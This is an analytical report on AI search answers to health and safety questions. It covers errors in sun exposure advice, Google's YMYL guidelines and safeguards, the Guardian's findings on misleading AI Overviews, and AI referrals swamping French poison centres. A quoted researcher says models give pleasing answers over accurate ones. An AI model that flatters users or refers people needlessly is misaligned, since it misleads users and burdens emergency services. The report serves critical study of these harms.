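| Questions about sun exposure | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of answers that are falsely reassuring | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Share of those answers that people act on | 5% | 20% | 50% |
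| Share of those people who burn as a result | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Extra burns | 25 | 2,000 | 32,500 |

The error rates have some basis in studies of other health questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5% to 13% of four AI models' answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe. Coincidentally, 13% of all the overviews graded by Agnoli and colleagues contained a claim physicians had warned against. Neither study is about UV, and an unsafe answer isn't always a falsely reassuring one.

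The other two shares are closer to guesses, but the trial of cheap UV meters offers a rough check. If the low readings caused all the extra burns among volunteers with meters (28% of sunbathing days, against 22% without), about 6% of the wrong readings led to an extra burn. The middle column implies 4%. But the readings may not have caused the extra burns, and many people who ask about UV aren't sunbathing.

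The highest estimate is 1,300 times the lowest, so the 2,000 figure is an illustration, not a finding. The easiest input to measure would be the share of falsely reassuring answers, by comparing AI answers with official readings.

With these numbers, the NHS rating rises from class 1 for one user to class 4, which is unacceptable, for a provider that answers a million questions. For one user, an ordinary burn from a wrong index is a minor injury with a low likelihood. Across a million answers, several people will almost certainly burn, even on the lowest estimate, which counts as a significant harm with a very high likelihood.

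However, the matrix also counts inconvenience to several people as significant. A search engine that is certain to give a few users the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy would therefore be in class 4. At a search engine's scale, almost every error becomes unacceptable, so a provider can't use the matrix to decide which to fix first. A limit on the rate of harm, such as a maximum number of extra burns per million answers, would be more useful.

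In NOHARM's scoring, a severe harm weighs as much as 24 mild ones, so 2,000 mild burns would equal about 83 severe harms. But the researchers chose those weights because they kept the ranking of AI models stable, and didn't base them on how much patients suffer. Perset and Aranda accept that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one but set no threshold. It may be clearer to describe the harm directly. If each burn hurts for two days, 2,000 burns cause 4,000 days of sore skin, spread across people who mostly recover without treatment.

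### Cancer that appears decades later

The NHS levels depend partly on how quickly a patient recovers. A sunburn that fades within days therefore counts as minor, even though the same UV dose may slightly raise the person's lifetime risk of cancer.

Cancer can be rated as major harm, because that level includes conditions with a fatal prognosis. But one burn adds so little to one person's risk that the likelihood of cancer would be rated "very low", which gives class 2. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra burn adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a later melanoma. If people asked a million questions a day for 100 summer days, the middle estimate would mean 200,000 extra burns and two melanomas, and nobody would know which two people had developed melanoma because of a wrong answer.

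That also makes it almost impossible for such a cancer to count as an AI incident, because someone would have to trace it to an AI answer decades later. Without that link, the event would still be classified as a hazard, even if the cancer had killed someone. The delay itself wouldn't rule it out, since the OECD's definition has no time limit, and Perset and Aranda note that the harms of serious incidents can be prolonged. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm. Both matter for UV damage, but the definitions of incident and hazard don't grade events by either.

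Counting extra UV dose as well as burns would capture some of the harm these scales miss. In the 3-versus-10 example, the extra dose is 2.3 MED. A provider could estimate the total extra dose from its errors the same way it would estimate the number of burns. The total would include doses to people whose skin never reddened but whose cancer risk may still have risen slightly. It couldn't be converted into a number of cancers, because nobody knows how much risk each extra MED adds.

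### Doctors' cases and everyday searches

NOHARM's 24.6% doesn't apply to ordinary searches. Its cases come from doctors who were puzzled enough to consult a specialist. A good answer to one is a full plan of tests, treatment and follow-up, so a model can leave out much more than it could when answering "how long can I stay in the sun?" The 5% to 13% that Draelos and colleagues found for patients' questions is probably a better guide, although they used older models and a different definition of unsafe.

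The other benchmarks aren't samples of real searches either. HealthBench's conversations are largely written by AI models, according to *ClinConsensus*, and Gringras chose situations in which caution conflicts with good care. A test of UV answers would need questions people actually type, including short ones that leave out skin type and medicines.

These benchmarks also measure potential harm, meaning what could happen if someone followed the advice. *First, do NOHARM* warns against reading its results as rates of real injuries. It also describes a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each, with different levels of access to AI. The doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they didn't simply do what it recommended. They often left out good suggestions it had made, and presumably rejected some bad ones too. Someone without medical training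 will find it harder to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

Whether people are worse off for asking an AI depends on what they would have done otherwise, as well as on the harm from wrong answers. In the NOHARM study, doing nothing had more potential for harm than the advice of any AI model tested. The equivalent for UV is going outside without checking the index, perhaps judging the sun by how warm it feels. An AI that is right 95% of the time could easily prevent more burns than it causes among people who would otherwise do that, but it would probably cause more than it prevents if it replaced a weather card that is right 99% of the time.

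## What do search providers say they do with health and safety questions?

Google sets a higher standard for topics where bad information could seriously harm people, which it calls Your Money or Your Life (YMYL) topics. *General Guidelines* (2025), Google's manual for the people who rate its search results, defines the term. A topic can be YMYL because it is dangerous in itself, as self-harm is, or because inaccurate information about it could hurt someone. Google's examples of the second kind include heart attack symptoms and what to do in an earthquake, where even mild inaccuracies could matter. The harm can be to health, safety, finances or society, and can fall on people other than the reader.

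Google treats YMYL as a spectrum and illustrates it with examples, including these:

| Kind of topic | Clear YMYL | May be YMYL | Not or unlikely YMYL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evacuation routes for a tsunami | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Shopping | Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

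UV, tides and air quality aren't among Google's examples of YMYL topics. Google puts weather forecasts in the middle column, explaining that a slightly inaccurate forecast usually does no harm and that people often just ask their family about the weather.

That reasoning works for small errors in the UV index. But an AI that uses the wrong town or an old page can give a 3 when the index is 10, and someone who relies on that number could get sunburned.

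For unclear cases, Google tells raters to consider whether a careful person would seek experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm. If most people would be happy to ask a friend, the topic is probably not YMYL. By these tests the doxycycline question is YMYL, because a careful person would ask a pharmacist or read the leaflet. The UV-index question belongs with weather forecasts. The burn-time question is harder to place, because many people would ask a friend how long they can lie in the sun, but the friend's answer could be badly wrong for someone with fairer skin.

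### What raters' scores control

About 16,000 people rate Google's search results, according to *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), an article on the marketing blog TheGuideX. The article also says that the September 2025 guidelines were still current in April 2026. Raters judge how well a page achieves its purpose (Page Quality) and how well a result serves the person searching (Needs Met). Google sets very high Page Quality standards for clear "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, which include health and safety.

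Google tells raters that no single rating can directly move a page up or down. The company uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work and to supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a common test in which a rater compares the current system's results with those from a proposed change. Suppose a change shortened answers to the burn-time question by dropping a sentence about medicines. If raters noticed and preferred the longer version, that would count against the change. But raters see only a sample of results, so they can't stop a wrong answer from reaching a particular user.

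Raters might not notice the missing sentence either. Google asks them for experience using the web as an ordinary user, knowledge of the guidelines, and practice, but not medical training. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, even an AI grader looking for errors in general passed many overviews that made claims physicians had specifically warned against. Raters must know the country they represent, which should help with sun advice, since an Australian is more likely than a Norwegian to spot advice that is not cautious enough for Queensland.

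Google's John Mueller said in May 2026 that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", though people who run websites often read them that way. Search Engine Roundtable, the trade news site that reported his comment, added that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both statements can be true, but a YMYL label in the guidelines doesn't prove that Google's software gives the topic special treatment.

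The YMYL label plays some part in AI answers. In its March 2025 account of AI Overviews, Google promised "an even higher bar" for the sources it uses on YMYL searches, but didn't explain how its software recognises these searches. Google has also added examples of AI Overviews to the raters' manual, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, but described the revision as minor.

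### Which errors could each safeguard catch?

Providers can prevent or soften a harmful answer in seven main ways. The entries in this table are inferences from how each safeguard is meant to work.

| Safeguard | "What is the UV index here now?" | "How long can I stay out without burning?" | "Do I need extra protection while taking doxycycline?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the AI answer | Prevents an old or wrong-town figure | Prevents one "safe time" for everyone | Prevents false reassurance, but also blocks a useful warning |
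| Use a data service | Catches an old or wrong-town figure | Corrects the index only | No effect |
| Prefer authoritative sources | Little effect if the page is old | May bring in WHO's advice against burn times | Should find the drug's sunlight warning |
| Check statements against sources | Catches an invented number, but not an old one | Catches a misquoted table, but not one for the wrong skin type | Catches a false statement, but not a missing one |
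| Ask for missing details | Catches the wrong town | Catches an unknown skin type or medicine | Could add skin type and destination |
| Warn or refer | Can send the user to an official forecast | Can supply the missing point about medicines | Can send the user to a pharmacist |
| Remove reported answers | Too late, as the reading has changed | Stops a bad answer from recurring | Stops a bad answer from recurring |

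### Withholding the AI answer

Before AI Overviews existed, Google was already holding back some featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it shows above ordinary results. In 2022, Google said it had trained its systems to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", and that this had cut the number of snippets shown in such cases by 40%. The same approach might help with a question about the health benefits of indoor tanning, which ChatGPT answered poorly in the 2024 study by Cai and colleagues, although the premise that tanning has such benefits is much less obviously false.

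After some of its AI overviews gave odd answers in 2024, such as suggesting glue to make cheese stick to pizza, Google (2024) announced more than a dozen technical changes. It made overviews rarer for nonsensical questions and for searches where they weren't proving helpful, and limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content that could contain misleading advice. It also said it had made "additional triggering refinements" for health, meaning changes to when an overview appears, but didn't specify which questions they affected.

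Google then showed fewer health overviews for a few weeks. An informal check in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Showing More Health Related AI Overviews* (2024) found that they were back in large numbers by late June, though not for more serious subjects such as heart attacks and cancer. The audit by Agnoli and colleagues found that Google now answers most detailed health questions with AI.

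In its 2025 account, Google listed situations in which it tries not to show an overview, including searches on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics and searches for which the web has little good information. More generally, it wants overviews to appear only when it has high confidence in their quality. These criteria don't clearly cover sun exposure, because sunbathing isn't a highly sensitive topic and there are plenty of good pages about it. An overview could also meet the confidence requirement but give the UV index for the wrong Newcastle, if the figure came from a reliable page.

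When Google withholds an overview, people can still get an AI answer by clicking on AI Mode, which Google designed to answer far more questions. AI Mode shows ordinary results instead when Google lacks confidence in its answer, but that depends on the same kind of judgement. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that users can't turn off either feature and that attaching a photo to a search opens AI Mode automatically. Someone who photographs a packet of doxycycline and asks about the sun would go straight to AI Mode, whatever Google's rules for overviews are.

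### Taking live readings from a data service

Google has shown a weather card for UV that uses a weather provider's figures and the WHO scale. In 2025, Google said that AI Mode may show web links or "existing Search features" instead of an AI answer, and these features would presumably include the UV card. But Google's example was a search by someone who might be at risk of self-harm, and it didn't mention weather.

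Google tried to keep overviews off hard news in 2024 because freshness and factuality are important there. Both are also important for a UV reading. Google may already treat many weather questions the same way, since Xu and colleagues rarely got an overview for climate searches.

A data service corrects the UV index but not the advice that an AI bases on it. To give a burn time, the system would also need the hourly forecast and have to use the right hours. It would still lack information about the user's skin type and medicines.

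### Choosing sources and checking against them

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* covers how the company chooses the pages it links to and checks that responses are accurate. According to the passage quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), Google first makes sure that the ranked search results are relevant, then gives the model snippets from them as a basis for the overview. Google also runs checks before showing the response and continues to evaluate responses afterwards.

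The use of snippets could explain some omissions. Suppose a good health page has a table of burn times near the top and a warning near the bottom about medicines that make skin burn faster. If the snippet contains only the table, the model may have no warning to pass on. Its answer would match an authoritative source, but someone taking doxycycline, one of those medicines, could burn sooner than the answer suggests.

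Preferring authoritative sources doesn't help much when two of them disagree, as WHO and Sánchez-Pérez and colleagues do about whether to publish burn times. Google also weighs quality, relevance, clear layout and diversity of sources when it picks the links that users see, so these aren't necessarily the most authoritative ones.

Checking statements against sources should catch a number that the model made up. It is less useful for the UV index, because yesterday's forecast page fully supports yesterday's figure. A burn time is difficult to check for another reason, which is that the system may have calculated it. For someone with an MED of 250 joules per square metre at a UV index of 7:

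250 / (0.025 × 7) = 1,429 seconds, or about 24 minutes

If no page gives this figure for this person, a checker that accepts only statements found on a page would reject a correct answer. One that allows calculations has to verify the arithmetic, the UV index and the MED, and the MED is usually a guess.

Google also tries to make AI Mode more accurate through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs. The training favours statements that are likely to be accurate and that the model's sources support. It also encourages the model to look up additional facts, which could reduce omissions, such as failing to mention that some medicines make skin burn faster. But Google's list of what it measures in overviews, which may be only a selection, covers factuality, length, format and clarity, not completeness. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, missing content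 accounted for most of the accuracy points that overviews lost.

Google's AI answers depend on its ranking systems, so a change to ranking can also change health advice. In November 2026, Google announced a new Gemini model for Search a couple of days after it began a major ranking update. Schwartz objected to the overlap. If an overview's advice about sunscreen changed that week, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the new model or the new ranking had caused the change.

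Google asks other publishers for a stricter check than it applies to its own AI overviews. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that Google now tells website owners to fact-check all AI-generated content manually before publishing it. Google explained that generative models "don't retrieve facts" but predict a likely sequence of words. The comparison with overviews is slightly unfair, since Google's system retrieves pages before the model writes, and nobody could check every overview by hand. Retrieval reduces the risk of error but doesn't remove it, because a model still writes the sentences.

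### Asking for missing details

In 2025, Google described how users can ask AI Mode follow-up questions, but did not describe AI Mode asking users for more information. If it doesn't ask about skin type and medicines, users have to mention them unprompted, and many people who ask how long they can stay in the sun won't know that these affect the answer.

An overview is poorly suited to conversation, but it can give a conditional answer. It could list burn times for several skin types and add that some medicines shorten them, although WHO's objection to burn times would still apply. A safer answer would leave out the times and recommend that people cover up sooner if they burn easily or take a medicine that reacts with sunlight.

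An assistant that can read a user's medical records, with permission, could find the doxycycline prescription without asking. This would help someone who doesn't know that the drug matters, but not a traveller who bought malaria tablets abroad and has no record of them.

### Warnings and referrals

Google says that for many "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) searches, its AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. Because this covers many such searches but not all, a health overview without a warning doesn't necessarily break Google's rules. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* describes a more general message that advises people to check important information in more than one place. When Google defended the accuracy of overviews in 2026, it also pointed to its long-standing warning that AI responses can contain mistakes,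 according to Search Engine Land.

A general warning doesn't show users which part of an answer might be wrong. Someone who reads "30 minutes is safe" above a note that AI makes mistakes has no reason to wonder whether their antibiotic reacts with sunlight. A specific warning, such as "ask a pharmacist whether your medicines react with sunlight", alerts them to the risk that the answer left out.

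The right referral also depends on the question. Someone who wants the UV index needs an official forecast, not a doctor. Someone on doxycycline can get good advice from a pharmacist, but the answer should also tell them not to stop taking the drug in the meantime.

### Removing answers after a complaint

Google collects feedback on its AI overviews and removes those that break its content policies. It can also stop showing overviews for a question, as it did for questions about liver tests, according to EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*. Those overviews gave normal ranges for test results without accounting for differences such as age and sex. An overview that gives one burn time for every skin type has the same fault, so Google could reasonably withhold it too.

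Google (2024) reported that it found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an overview. This is not an error rate, because it covers only content that Google found and judged to be potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies. In the 2026 audit by Agnoli and colleagues, about 13% of the health overviews contained a claim that physicians had warned against. At one in 7 million, a sample of 3,474 overviews would be very unlikely to contain even one violation. The two figures come from different years and kinds of questions, but that can't explain such a large gap. Google must be counting something much narrower than bad medical advice, or finding very little of it.

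Removal also depends on someone noticing the error, and by the time anyone complains about a UV reading, it is out of date. Google prefers to fix broad groups of searches instead of single ones, which makes more sense for live readings. If a reading was wrong because the system treats old articles as current, one correction could improve the answers for every town.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity

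Microsoft, which runs Bing and Copilot, has emphasised grounding. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 Jordi Ribas, who leads Microsoft's search and AI work, called grounding "the connective tissue between generative models and the world's information". It explains that a grounded response comes with a record of the passages behind it, the searches that found them and the part of the answer that each passage supports. Someone could use this record to see that a UV index came from a page about the wrong town. Grounding is a general technique, though, and works the same way for health questions as for any others.

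OpenAI has commented on health more directly. After the bromide case, it told Live Science that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Its HealthBench test also covers emergency referrals and questions that leave out important details. A developer can use a test like this to check whether a new model asks about missing details more often than the old one, but the test doesn't stop bad answers from reaching users.

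Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so it has the same problems with old pages and missing warnings as Google. In the 2025 test, both also returned different sources when asked why a medical procedure is safe than when asked why it is dangerous. Google acknowledges a similar effect in AI Mode, where asking why an iguana is a good pet may get a different response from asking why it isn't. It compares this to ordinary Search, which also tries to match what the person seems to be looking for. This matching is riskier for questions about medicines than for questions about pets.

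### Is UV a health question or a weather question?

How well these safeguards work for UV questions may depend on whether the system treats the question as health or weather. A weather question is more likely to get a live figure from a data service. A health question should get better sources and perhaps a referral, but the system may take the UV index from an article. The burn-time question needs both a live figure and the extra care that Google promises for health questions.

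Google could make its position clearer by adding sun exposure to its table of YMYL examples, but it would be hard to choose a column because the harm from a slightly wrong burn time depends on the person and the conditions. For someone with dark skin on a spring morning, the error is about as harmless as imperfect advice on toothbrushes. It could cause a painful burn for a fair-skinned person who takes doxycycline and is out in the tropics at noon.

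Tide times are even harder to classify by topic. A wrong tide time matters little to someone photographing a harbour, but it put the two people who waded back from Sully Island at risk of drowning. Their question probably looked like a request for a simple fact. If they had mentioned that they planned to walk across the causeway, a system that considered users' plans could have treated the question more like one about tsunami evacuation routes than one about the weather.

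## How well have those safeguards worked?

In early January 2026, the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. Its journalists had run a range of health searches and shown the overviews to charities, medical experts and patient groups, according to *The Guardian*, Search Engine Journal's summary of the investigation. The published examples show which errors got past Google's safeguards, and what Google did after a national newspaper pointed them out. They don't show how often overviews are wrong, because the Guardian chose the answers that worried these reviewers.

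### A diet, a liver test and a Pap test

One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect", because many of these patients need fatty food to gain or maintain weight. Those who lose too much weight may not be well enough for treatment, and specialists quoted in Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) thought the advice could increase the risk of dying. The same advice would be sensible for many other people, so the system could have taken it from a good page about healthy eating.

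Another overview answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with a list of numbers. In Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report by UK health charities, the British Liver Trust says the first summary was accurate only for adult men. The summary cited three American sources and one Indian one, although both countries use different standards from the UK. The trust says the figures could differ from what British doctors consider normal by up to a factor of 10.

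The list could lead some people with serious liver disease to skip a follow-up appointment because their results are normal. It could also worry others needlessly, since 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver.

The third error appeared when The Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, searched for "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests" and got an overview that listed a Pap test. Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* explains that a Pap test looks for cell changes that could lead to cervical cancer, so that doctors can treat them in time. It doesn't detect vaginal cancer. A woman with symptoms might decide not to see a doctor because her last Pap test was clear.

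When the charity repeated the search, it got a different summary that drew on different sources. This makes the safeguards hard to check from outside, because someone who sees a good answer can't assume the next person will see it too.

The charities already knew about two of these errors. Their report, which followed a March 2025 meeting of 70 health organisations, included the pancreatic cancer diet and the liver question, word for word. The Patient Information Forum made the report public in December 2025, in an announcement carried by the British Heart Foundation's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI summaries on search engines*. It is unclear when Google first saw these examples, but the liver overview disappeared only after the Guardian wrote about it.

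### "Not inaccurate"

Google first told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It said that, as far as it could tell, the overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said that the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful, and about as accurate as its featured snippets.

Later in January, Google told The Independent (*Google removes multiple AI health summaries*) that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it.

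Google's clinicians and the charities could both be right about the liver tests. Every number in the list may have been correct for an adult man, and the error was leaving out that the numbers differ for other people. Reviewers looking for false statements will pass an answer like that. The pancreatic cancer advice is harder to defend this way, because the charity says patients need the opposite. Google's phrase "in many instances" allows for some wrong answers, but Google didn't say which answers its clinicians had accepted.

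The claim about high-quality websites has not always held up either. Mendès France (2026), in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, tested overviews in France, where Google introduced them in July 2026. In one test, all 24 overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without any warning. Paris's public hospital group removed Perronne as head of a department in 2020, and 24 medical societies reject the form of "chronic Lyme" that he defends. Google's systems may not have applied their strictest standards to the example search, "book on Lyme disease", because someone typing it is looking for a book rather than treatment. But someone who is ill could easily choose a treatment because of such a book.

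A reputable source can also be unsuitable for a particular reader. Melanoma Focus, another UK charity, searched for uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer, and found that the AI result linked to an outdated 2016 journal article, Wikipedia and a US organisation but not to the UK's national guidelines. Radiotherapy UK objected to an overview that described skin reactions to radiotherapy as "redness" because, it says, that description is accurate only for white patients. An answer about sunburn could make the same mistake by telling someone with dark skin to go indoors when their skin turns red.

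### Two overviews removed, other wordings left

On 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the overviews for the question about liver blood tests and the same question worded with "liver function tests". Two days later, Gizmodo ran both searches and got no overview (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). Google wouldn't comment on individual removals. Deliberate removal is likely because two checks on different days found the overviews missing, whereas a single absence could be due to the usual variation between searches.

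Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), still produced AI answers. Google told The Independent that it was reviewing these as well.

Removing overviews one question at a time can't cover all the ways people phrase a question. Blocking the two wordings that a newspaper printed mainly protects people who use those exact words. Someone who copies an abbreviation from their test results will type a different search from someone who writes a full sentence. If there are five common names for the liver test, four ways to ask what is normal and three word orders, that already makes 60 searches.

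Correcting the answers would probably work better than blocking particular questions. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust told the Guardian that the overviews failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can get normal test results. Adding this warning to every answer about liver tests would fix the most dangerous omission, however people worded the question. Similarly, requiring every answer about burn times to mention medicines would do more than blocking the question "how long can I stay in the sun?"

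Charities have tried correcting answers themselves. One overview described primary progressive and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages, when they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The overview became correct after the MS Society published a web page that answered the question directly. But the charity had found the error by chance, and the charities say in their report that they can't afford to keep finding and correcting AI errors this way.

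### Warnings that come late

Google says its AI overviews give health warnings. In February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that users saw no such warning when Google first showed them medical advice. Schwartz reported that some overviews now open expanded, which can put more text above a warning at the end.

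This finding may be consistent with Google's earlier reply that the disputed overviews recommended expert advice, because an overview can tell someone to see a doctor in its own text without carrying a general disclaimer. Overviews usually give this advice well in emergencies, according to the audit by Agnoli and colleagues. The lack of a disclaimer is more likely to matter for questions that don't look urgent. Someone asking for the normal range of a liver test may not mention their symptoms, and someone asking about burn times may not mention that they take doxycycline.

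The charities also asked Google to make it much clearer which content comes from an AI. In October 2026, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the "AI Overview" label was missing from some desktop results but still appeared on phones. Google may have been testing a new design. A user who can't tell that an AI wrote the answer has less reason to check it.

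### Do citations and warnings change what people do?

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were either relevant or random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

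The result about checking is harder to interpret, because the participants chose whether to check. Reading the sources may have made participants more sceptical, or sceptical participants may have been more likely to read the sources. The experiment also measured how much people said they trusted an answer, which may not match whether they would follow it.

The effect of links on trust is still worrying, because few people open the links in overviews. Someone could trust "the UV index is 3" because there is a link beside it, and leave the sunscreen at home without noticing that the link leads to a page about the wrong town.

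Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Gregory that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically. He said people need them because AI models still invent information or give pleasing answers over accurate ones, and because users may leave out context or misjudge their own symptoms. His argument is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion, not a trial result. A general disclaimer could also lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

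A trial of warnings on sun advice would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people the same answer about burn times with either no warning, a general warning at the end, or a sentence at the top about medicines and fair skin. They could then ask how long each person would stay out and whether they would check their medicines. They could also follow some of them on a sunny weekend to see whether they did what they had said they would.

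There is stronger evidence, though not from an experiment, that people act when an AI gives them a specific instruction and a phone number.

### Too many calls to French poison centres

In November 2026, several of France's eight poison centres, which advise the public and hospitals by phone, said that AI answers were overwhelming them with calls about harmless situations. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that calls had risen by as much as 100% or more since Google launched its overviews in France on 23 July. AFP's report, carried by Noovo Info as *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), describes people asking about a yogurt one day past its date or a salad that had a slug in it. Some apologised for calling about something that seemed trivial, but said the AI answer had frightened them and given them the centre's number.

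The July and August figures include about three weeks before the launch. If calls were at their normal level until 23 July, the whole rise came in 40 of the 62 days, so the increase on those days was about 1.55 times the two-month figure. The third column below includes this adjustment. The last column combines AFP's figures with those in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026), an article on the French health site Medisite.

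| Centre | Rise in July–August | Estimated rise after 23 July | Other reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | 121% | 140% recently |
| Bordeaux | 51% | 79% | 42% to 51% |
| Lyon | 33% | 51% | 33% |
| Toulouse | 22% | 34% | Doubled or tripled, to 250–300 calls a day |
| Paris | Not reported | Not reported | Over 100% |

The adjustment brings Marseille's summer figure close to its recent one. It doesn't explain the difference between Toulouse's figures, where either calls rose much further in the autumn or the two reports counted different things.

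AI may have caused much of the increase. The timing is consistent with this, and Langrand said that in at least half of calls to the Paris centre, people mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or a similar tool. That share is consistent with a doubling of calls, because if all the additional calls came from AI users, they would make up half of the total. Ordinary growth is too slow to explain the increase. In Switzerland, poison consultations rose by 4.6% in 2025, slightly more than the usual 2% to 4% a year, according to Swissinfo's *Calls to Switzerland’s poison hotline on the rise* (2026).

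The evidence has gaps. Someone who says they consulted Google may have found the number in an ordinary search result, and some of these people would have called anyway. The figures also come from the centres, whose association asked the health ministry on 14 October for an additional €2 million a year. The ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions. Measuring the effect properly would require a sample of calls, each with the AI answer that prompted it.

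Calls about harmless food can endanger other people. The Marseille centre has a single line for the public and for hospital doctors, who may urgently need an antidote for a patient in a coma. Katharina von Fabeck, who runs the centre, said it gets 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m. Assuming five minutes per call, that would keep more than three people constantly on the phone, but only one person is on duty at night. In Paris, two doctors have already quit.

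Korvaul says the problem arises because AI developers make their systems automatically refer people in order to avoid legal liability. That is possible, but the companies may instead be trying to keep people safe. They have reason to be cautious, since France's medicines agency, ANSM, warns in *Médicaments et traitements* that AI advice about medicines can be dangerous.

Some of these referrals are appropriate. Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* describes a 32-year-old pregnant woman who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI what to do. It told her to call poison control, and within minutes she was talking to a specialist in New Jersey. The Belgian Poison Centre reports in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) that some calls prompted by AI are very relevant, while others involve no risk of poisoning. Some callers just want an expert to confirm what an AI has told them.

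Simply telling the system to refer fewer people could do harm. It needs to distinguish eating a slug in a salad from taking the wrong medicine in pregnancy, and ask a question when it can't tell. The French centres are considering a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours, and adding more information to their website, as their Belgian colleagues have done. They also want AI companies to stop recommending them routinely. One of the doctors wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, but had received no reply when AFP published its report.

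UK charities have had almost the opposite problem. About 10% of the organisations at the March 2025 meeting reported fewer helpline calls, and half reported less website traffic. Most of those with less traffic blamed AI Overviews. People may call when an answer frightens them and includes a phone number, and stop looking when an answer seems complete. If so, the wording of a referral and where it appears in the answer matter more than whether there is a general disclaimer underneath.

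An AI should usually refer people with sun safety questions to a web page, such as a UV forecast, because a page can serve far more people on a hot day than a phone line can. If an AI told everyone with mild sunburn to call a doctor, it could overload a health service without preventing any burns.

### Should Google switch off AI answers to risky questions?

The UK charities want Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it fixes the accuracy and safety problems. They also asked why Google reversed what they describe as its original plan to leave health searches out of AI Overviews. More than 50 organisations have endorsed the recommendations.

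Suspending overviews on health would affect a large share of health searches. Ahrefs, a company that makes search-marketing tools, found an overview on 44.1% of medical searches in its "Your Money or Your Life" category, more than double the rate for all searches, according to Search Engine Journal. A suspension would prevent the pancreatic cancer error and every other wrong overview on health, including those nobody has noticed. It would also remove correct answers, and it wouldn't stop people from asking ChatGPT instead.

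Whether switching off AI overviews would make people safer depends on what they would find instead. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they need extra sun protection while taking doxycycline, and 90% of AI answers mention that the drug makes skin burn more easily. If only 70% of people would learn this from the ordinary results, switching off the overview would mean 200 fewer people get the warning. If 95% would learn it, 50 more people would get the warning. These percentages are invented, but they show why we can't judge from the error rate alone whether people would be safer without the overviews.

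The severity of the errors also matters. Missing a warning about doxycycline usually leads to a sunburn at worst, whereas a cancer patient who follows the wrong diet may lose the chance of treatment. It would be reasonable for search providers to withhold AI answers about diet during cancer treatment at an error rate they would accept for answers about sunscreen.

People with little access to health care have the most to lose, whether search providers show AI health answers or withhold them. Futurism calls the usual advice to consult a doctor instead of an AI "a tragically tall ask" because so many people face barriers to care. Without an AI answer, someone who can't afford an appointment may get no advice at all, which the NOHARM study rated as potentially more harmful than any model's advice. But they are also less likely to have a doctor who would catch an AI's mistake. Poison centres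 give advice without an appointment, so when needless calls block their lines, these people lose one of the few services they can easily use.

Users can already avoid overviews to some extent. The Eve Appeal suggests adding "-AI" to a search, which removes the overview, and using standard search instead of AI Mode for health questions. This may help people who already distrust AI answers, but the people most likely to be misled are those who see no reason to take these steps. The charities have asked for an obvious way to turn the overviews off.

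They have also proposed the less drastic option of sending critical health searches to content approved by Britain's National Health Service. Someone who asked about liver tests would see a page explaining why the ranges vary, instead of a list of numbers or an unsorted set of links. This would keep most of the benefit for people who can't see a doctor. It would work less well for someone with two illnesses and four medicines whose question no approved page covers. For that person, the best option may be an AI answer that asks for missing details and refers them to a pharmacist.

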